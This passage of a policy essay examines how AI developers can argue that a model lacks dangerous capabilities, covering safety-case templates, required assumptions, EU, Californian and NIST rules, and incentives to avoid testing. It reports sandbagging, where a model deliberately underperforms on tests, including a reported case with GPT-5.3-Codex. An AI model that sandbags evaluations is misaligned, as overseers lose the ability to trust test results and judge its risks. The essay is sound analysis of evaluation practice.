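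But the restated argument also supports less drastic conclusions, because developers can usually reduce their ignorance. They can run better tests, consult specialists, study similar models and tell other people what they find. The developer reading therefore supports testing and disclosure more directly than it supports limits on training. If capabilities were unpredictable in principle, no amount of preparation could tell developers what they were about to make, and the obvious remedies would be to train fewer or weaker models, or to prepare for almost anything.

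The argument also has to be made separately for each capability, because a company may know a lot about its model's skill at hacking and very little about its skill at manipulating people. The claim that developers do not know what their models can do is too broad to be useful, and a developer with good test results could fairly reject it for the capabilities it has tested.

### What training data can still tell us

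The data reading is no longer a premise, but what a model learned from still matters to the argument in several ways.

How a model was trained affects how likely it is to have a capability, and therefore how useful it is to test for that capability. For example, the publisher's forty chemistry textbooks were a good reason to set the exam.

It also affects which remedies could work, as we saw with virology. Where filtering would remove too much of what makes the model useful, developers will have to rely more on controlling access.

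Finally, the data can show whether the developers had a warning. The publisher could have found the textbooks by reading its own catalogue. A company whose model had combined hints from thousands of harmless documents would have a better excuse, because a full list of its data might not have revealed the danger. This matters when we judge how careful a developer was, even if the danger is the same.

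"We did not train it on that" supports the reassuring argument if it means that the developers searched for relevant material, removed what they found and can describe the search, because this makes the capability less likely. It is hardly evidence if it means only that they had other purposes in mind. In either case, they still have to test the model and explain how the results support the claim that it is safe.

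### How an inability argument works

In other industries, engineers present such arguments in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and a safety case should stay in use from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

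Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show what one might look like for hacking. Most of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI or at the UK's AISI. Their template argues that a model cannot significantly increase the risk of cyberattacks even if it has no safeguards. In outline, the developers would:

1. Divide attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones.
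2. List the ways in which the model could contribute to conventional attacks. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a data analyst with no security training might use the model to find and exploit flaws in the software of a power company.
3. Choose test tasks that stand in for the real activity, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and set a threshold based on what people with different levels of skill can do. The model fails to provide uplift if it cannot raise the analyst to the level of someone with one to three years' professional experience.
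4. Run the tests in suitable ways, such as letting the model work alone or giving it to people to use.
5. Show that a low score reflects a lack of ability. The testers may have put too little effort into prompts, tools and fine-tuning, or the model may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

To keep the list manageable, Goemans and colleagues start with the attacks that require the least skill from the model. They reason that if the model cannot help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.

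The case for inability comes from tests and reasons to think the tests would have revealed the capability. It doesn't depend on what the developers wanted or what the training data contained.

The template treats novel attacks differently, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. Here the developers need evidence that they are monitoring for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if they find one, and can take the model offline quickly. The template therefore handles unforeseen dangers with a plan for noticing and responding to them, not really with an inability argument.

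Goemans and colleagues also list ways the case could fail, which they call defeaters. Harm from a novel attack could arrive faster than anyone can respond, and companies have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. In 2024 they thought models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. That now looks out of date, since Apollo Research has seen GPT-5.3-Codex do this on some tests.

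The template treats each claim as simply true or false, but its creators suggest that attaching probabilities would be more realistic. Suppose that a safety case rests on six independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true (invented figures). The chance that all six are true is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

To be 95% confident in the whole case, the developers would need to be about 99.1% confident in each assumption. In practice, assumptions often fail together, so the overall confidence would be somewhat higher than the product of the individual figures. If an assumption fails, the developers lose their reason for thinking the model is safe, though it may still be safe.

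### Declaring the assumptions

Many companies already rely on arguments of this kind without writing them out. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify those assumptions to outside experts. Like the developer reading, their argument starts from ignorance. They write that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, "and sometimes not even then".

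For a model that already exists, they want developers to defend three assumptions:

- The developers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks could not succeed at the dangerous activity by some other route.
- The testers brought out the model's full relevant ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these when the danger is people misusing a model, provided their testers understand the threats as well as attackers do. They see no clear way to justify them when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it might find methods that would not occur to a person.

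Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. Developers often plan to watch for a precursor, an easier skill that should appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor has to come first and there is enough time between the two. In hacking, anyone who had treated Claude Opus 4.6's skill at finding vulnerabilities as a warning sign would have had very little time before Mythos Preview could also exploit them.

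Barnett and Thiergart would stop the development of high-risk systems unless their assumptions very probably hold, so the developer reading can still lead to a halt. Developers may eventually learn more, but not before they have to decide whether to continue. Whether that justifies stopping depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) takes a more flexible approach, in which the evidence required depends on how severe and reversible the possible errors are and on the alternatives. That seems better suited to most decisions, though the two approaches might require much the same thing for a model that could help cause a catastrophe.

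Stating an assumption gives critics something specific to dispute, though it does not make the assumption true. It is hard to argue with "Our tests found no dangerous capability," but a security expert can dispute "We assume that anyone who could carry out this attack could also solve these 40 challenges" by describing someone who could carry out the attack but not solve the challenges.

### Two claims rewritten

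A warning about Mythos Preview might say: "AI models are gaining dangerous skills that nobody trained them for. The latest one has taught itself to hack." A version that reports what the developer targeted, tested and expected could read:

Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to hack, but outsiders cannot see how much of the training taught the same skills. Before announcing the model, the company tested whether it could exploit flaws in part of the Firefox browser. The model produced 181 working exploits, while the company's previous leading model produced two in several hundred attempts. Nearly all the successes used the same two bugs, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. We do not know what result Anthropic's staff expected. The company limited access to the model because of what it found. Another developer could build a similar model,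 test it less thoroughly and release it to everyone without knowing what it can do.

The new version of the argument is less dramatic but still a warning. It also draws attention to the next developer's tests, which people can change.

For the reassuring claim, suppose the publisher says: "Our model cannot help anyone make a poison, because we trained it to answer letters." After some work, the publisher might be able to say this instead:

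> We trained this model to answer customers' letters and did not aim to teach it chemistry or toxicology. We removed 40 chemistry textbooks and 25 other books about poisons from its training data, though the rest of our catalogue may contain some of the same facts. Before testing, our advisers expected the model to know which garden plants are poisonous but not how to extract anything from them. In March, three outside toxicologists spent two weeks testing the version we plan to release, with its safeguards off and a search tool connected. It recognised most of the poisonous plants, but on questions about extraction it did worse than first-year chemistry students using a search engine. We therefore think the model is unlikely to give meaningful help to someone with no training in chemistry. We have not tested whether it would help a chemist. We will repeat the tests if we retrain the model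 or give it new tools.

This claim covers one danger, one kind of user and one version of the model. It could still be wrong, for example if the students were a poor standard of comparison, but a reader can see what would make it wrong. The claim now hardly depends on the publisher's original purpose.

A paragraph like this is too long for a headline, but a shorter version would keep most of its value if it covered what the developers aimed for, what they tested and at what level, and what they had expected.

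### Rules that refer to what developers know

Some laws and guidelines already deal with developers' expectations, although they do so in different ways.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof. Under Measure 3.2, companies that sign must do "open-ended testing of the model", "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

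The open-ended testing is meant to find things that developers have not foreseen, although CSET describes the code's safety chapter as guidance on securing models against foreseeable harms. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, does not define "emergent properties", which has several meanings. That probably does little harm, because "unexpected behaviours" covers what matters for safety. A more serious gap is that Measure 3.2 does not specify how much open-ended testing is enough.

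The code also requires companies to estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached, and to explain their assumptions. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for weak tests and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Over time, these requirements could produce the evidence that the premise about anticipation lacks. But the full documents go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

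Training data is less prominent in the code, which lists reviewing the data as one way to gather information and filtering it as one possible safeguard. Its examples are tampered data and text that might teach a model bad habits, not documents that teach a dangerous skill.

California's SB 53 is a binding law about catastrophic risk, which it defines as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a single event will kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

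In law, "foreseeable" usually refers to what a reasonable person in the same position could have expected, rather than what the company actually foresaw, so a company cannot avoid responsibility just by saying that it was surprised. But people can still disagree about what a reasonable AI developer would have expected, especially when experts' forecasts have been wrong by years. The definition would exclude dangers that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and these are a large part of what the argument for concern is about.

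Goodwin notes that the definition also excludes risks from publicly accessible information, so the source of a model's knowledge matters again. If a model repeats a method that anyone can find online, the exclusion may apply. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if a model assembles the method from a hundred public papers, which few people could do themselves.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts the most emphasis on anticipation, but its guidelines are voluntary. The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to anticipate "the possible ways in which malicious actors might use the model to cause harm" before they develop it. They would start by studying similar models already in use. Before training, they would list who might misuse the new model, what tasks an attacker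 would have to complete and which of those the model could help with. NIST acknowledges that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict, and advises developers whose forecasts are uncertain to test more often and plan more safeguards.

### When it pays not to look

Rules that depend on what a company knows could backfire. If a company must delay a release or pay for safeguards when it finds a dangerous capability, but has no such obligation when it doesn't find one, it is better off not looking.

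A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability. A good test costs $1 million, and safeguards cost $20 million if the test finds something. The expected cost of testing is:

$1 million + 0.3 × $20 million = $7 million

If the company does not test and the model has the capability, there is a 5% chance of serious harm. The overall chance of harm is then 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%. For a company that cares only about money, testing is worthwhile only if it would have to pay more than about $467 million for the harm. If the law excuses harm that the company did not foresee, it would never test. (All these figures are invented, and the example assumes that the test and the safeguards always work.)

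A duty to investigate changes the calculation because it lets a regulator punish a company for failing to test before anything has gone wrong. If the fine is $10 million and the chance of being caught is 80%, skipping the test would cost the company $8 million on average, which is already more than the test would cost.

Companies that sign the EU code must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must do this whatever they believe about their own model, so a company that built its model to write code must still assess the risk from biological weapons.

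It is harder to ensure that a company tests its model properly. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. The company would then complete the tests and the paperwork without learning anything useful. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* likewise warns against relying on documentation checklists, and recommends independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or institutional incentives threaten a credible review. All three conditions can apply when a company tests its own most profitable model.

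Courts in some countries can also treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they had known it. But this requires evidence that the company suspected the danger and chose not to check, and a company that never employed anyone likely to raise the question might leave none. Penalties for wilful ignorance are therefore useful alongside a duty to test, but they can't adequately replace it.

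A company that reports its results frankly may attract more criticism than one that reports them vaguely. Rules on what every company must report, including which tests it did not run, would reduce this disadvantage. The rules would have to let companies keep some details private, because a precise account of what a model can do could help an attacker.

### Choosing what to test

Even honest developers cannot test for everything, which is a premise of the original argument. But they can set priorities by starting from serious harms and working backwards, as Goemans and colleagues do with attacks and as the NIST draft recommends more generally. This would exclude most of what a model can do, such as writing sonnets or identifying birds. Testers can then concentrate on the steps where attackers currently fail and a model could help them succeed.

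This approach helps most with dangers that people already understand. The list includes only dangers that someone has thought of, so it can have the same gaps as the filters discussed earlier. A drug company that listed its worries before the Swiss conference might have left out toxic molecules. The assumption that easy attacks come before hard ones may also be wrong, because a model can be poor at something most professionals find simple and very good at something they find difficult.

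Open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of questions and follow up anything strange, can fill some of these gaps. But when *n* random trials find no examples of something, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below roughly 3/*n*. If 1,000 open-ended sessions turn up nothing dangerous, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 dangerous sessions per million. Even that assumes that the test sessions resemble real ones and that testers recognise a danger when they see it. Attackers also keep trying until something works, rather than using the model at random.

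Outside testers bring different ideas and usually have less to lose from a bad result. In the drug discovery case, the conference organisers raised the question of misuse. Under Measure 3.5 of the EU code, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

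Outside testing before release is less certain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires it unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, Mayer Brown (2025) reports. A developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits every year from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but later amendments removed this requirement.

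Outside testers can also miss things. Specialists in biological weapons are scarce, some of what they know is secret, and many testers use the same few benchmarks. Companies decide how much time testers get before a release, and may keep training the model afterwards, as happened with Mythos Preview. An outside test is most useful when the testers can choose their own questions and check the version the public will use.

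Some dangers will get past all of this, and the remaining protection is to watch how people use the model and respond quickly. That is much easier if the company runs the model on its own computers. Once the company publishes the parameters, anyone can keep a copy, so it cannot take the model back if it discovers a dangerous capability a month later.
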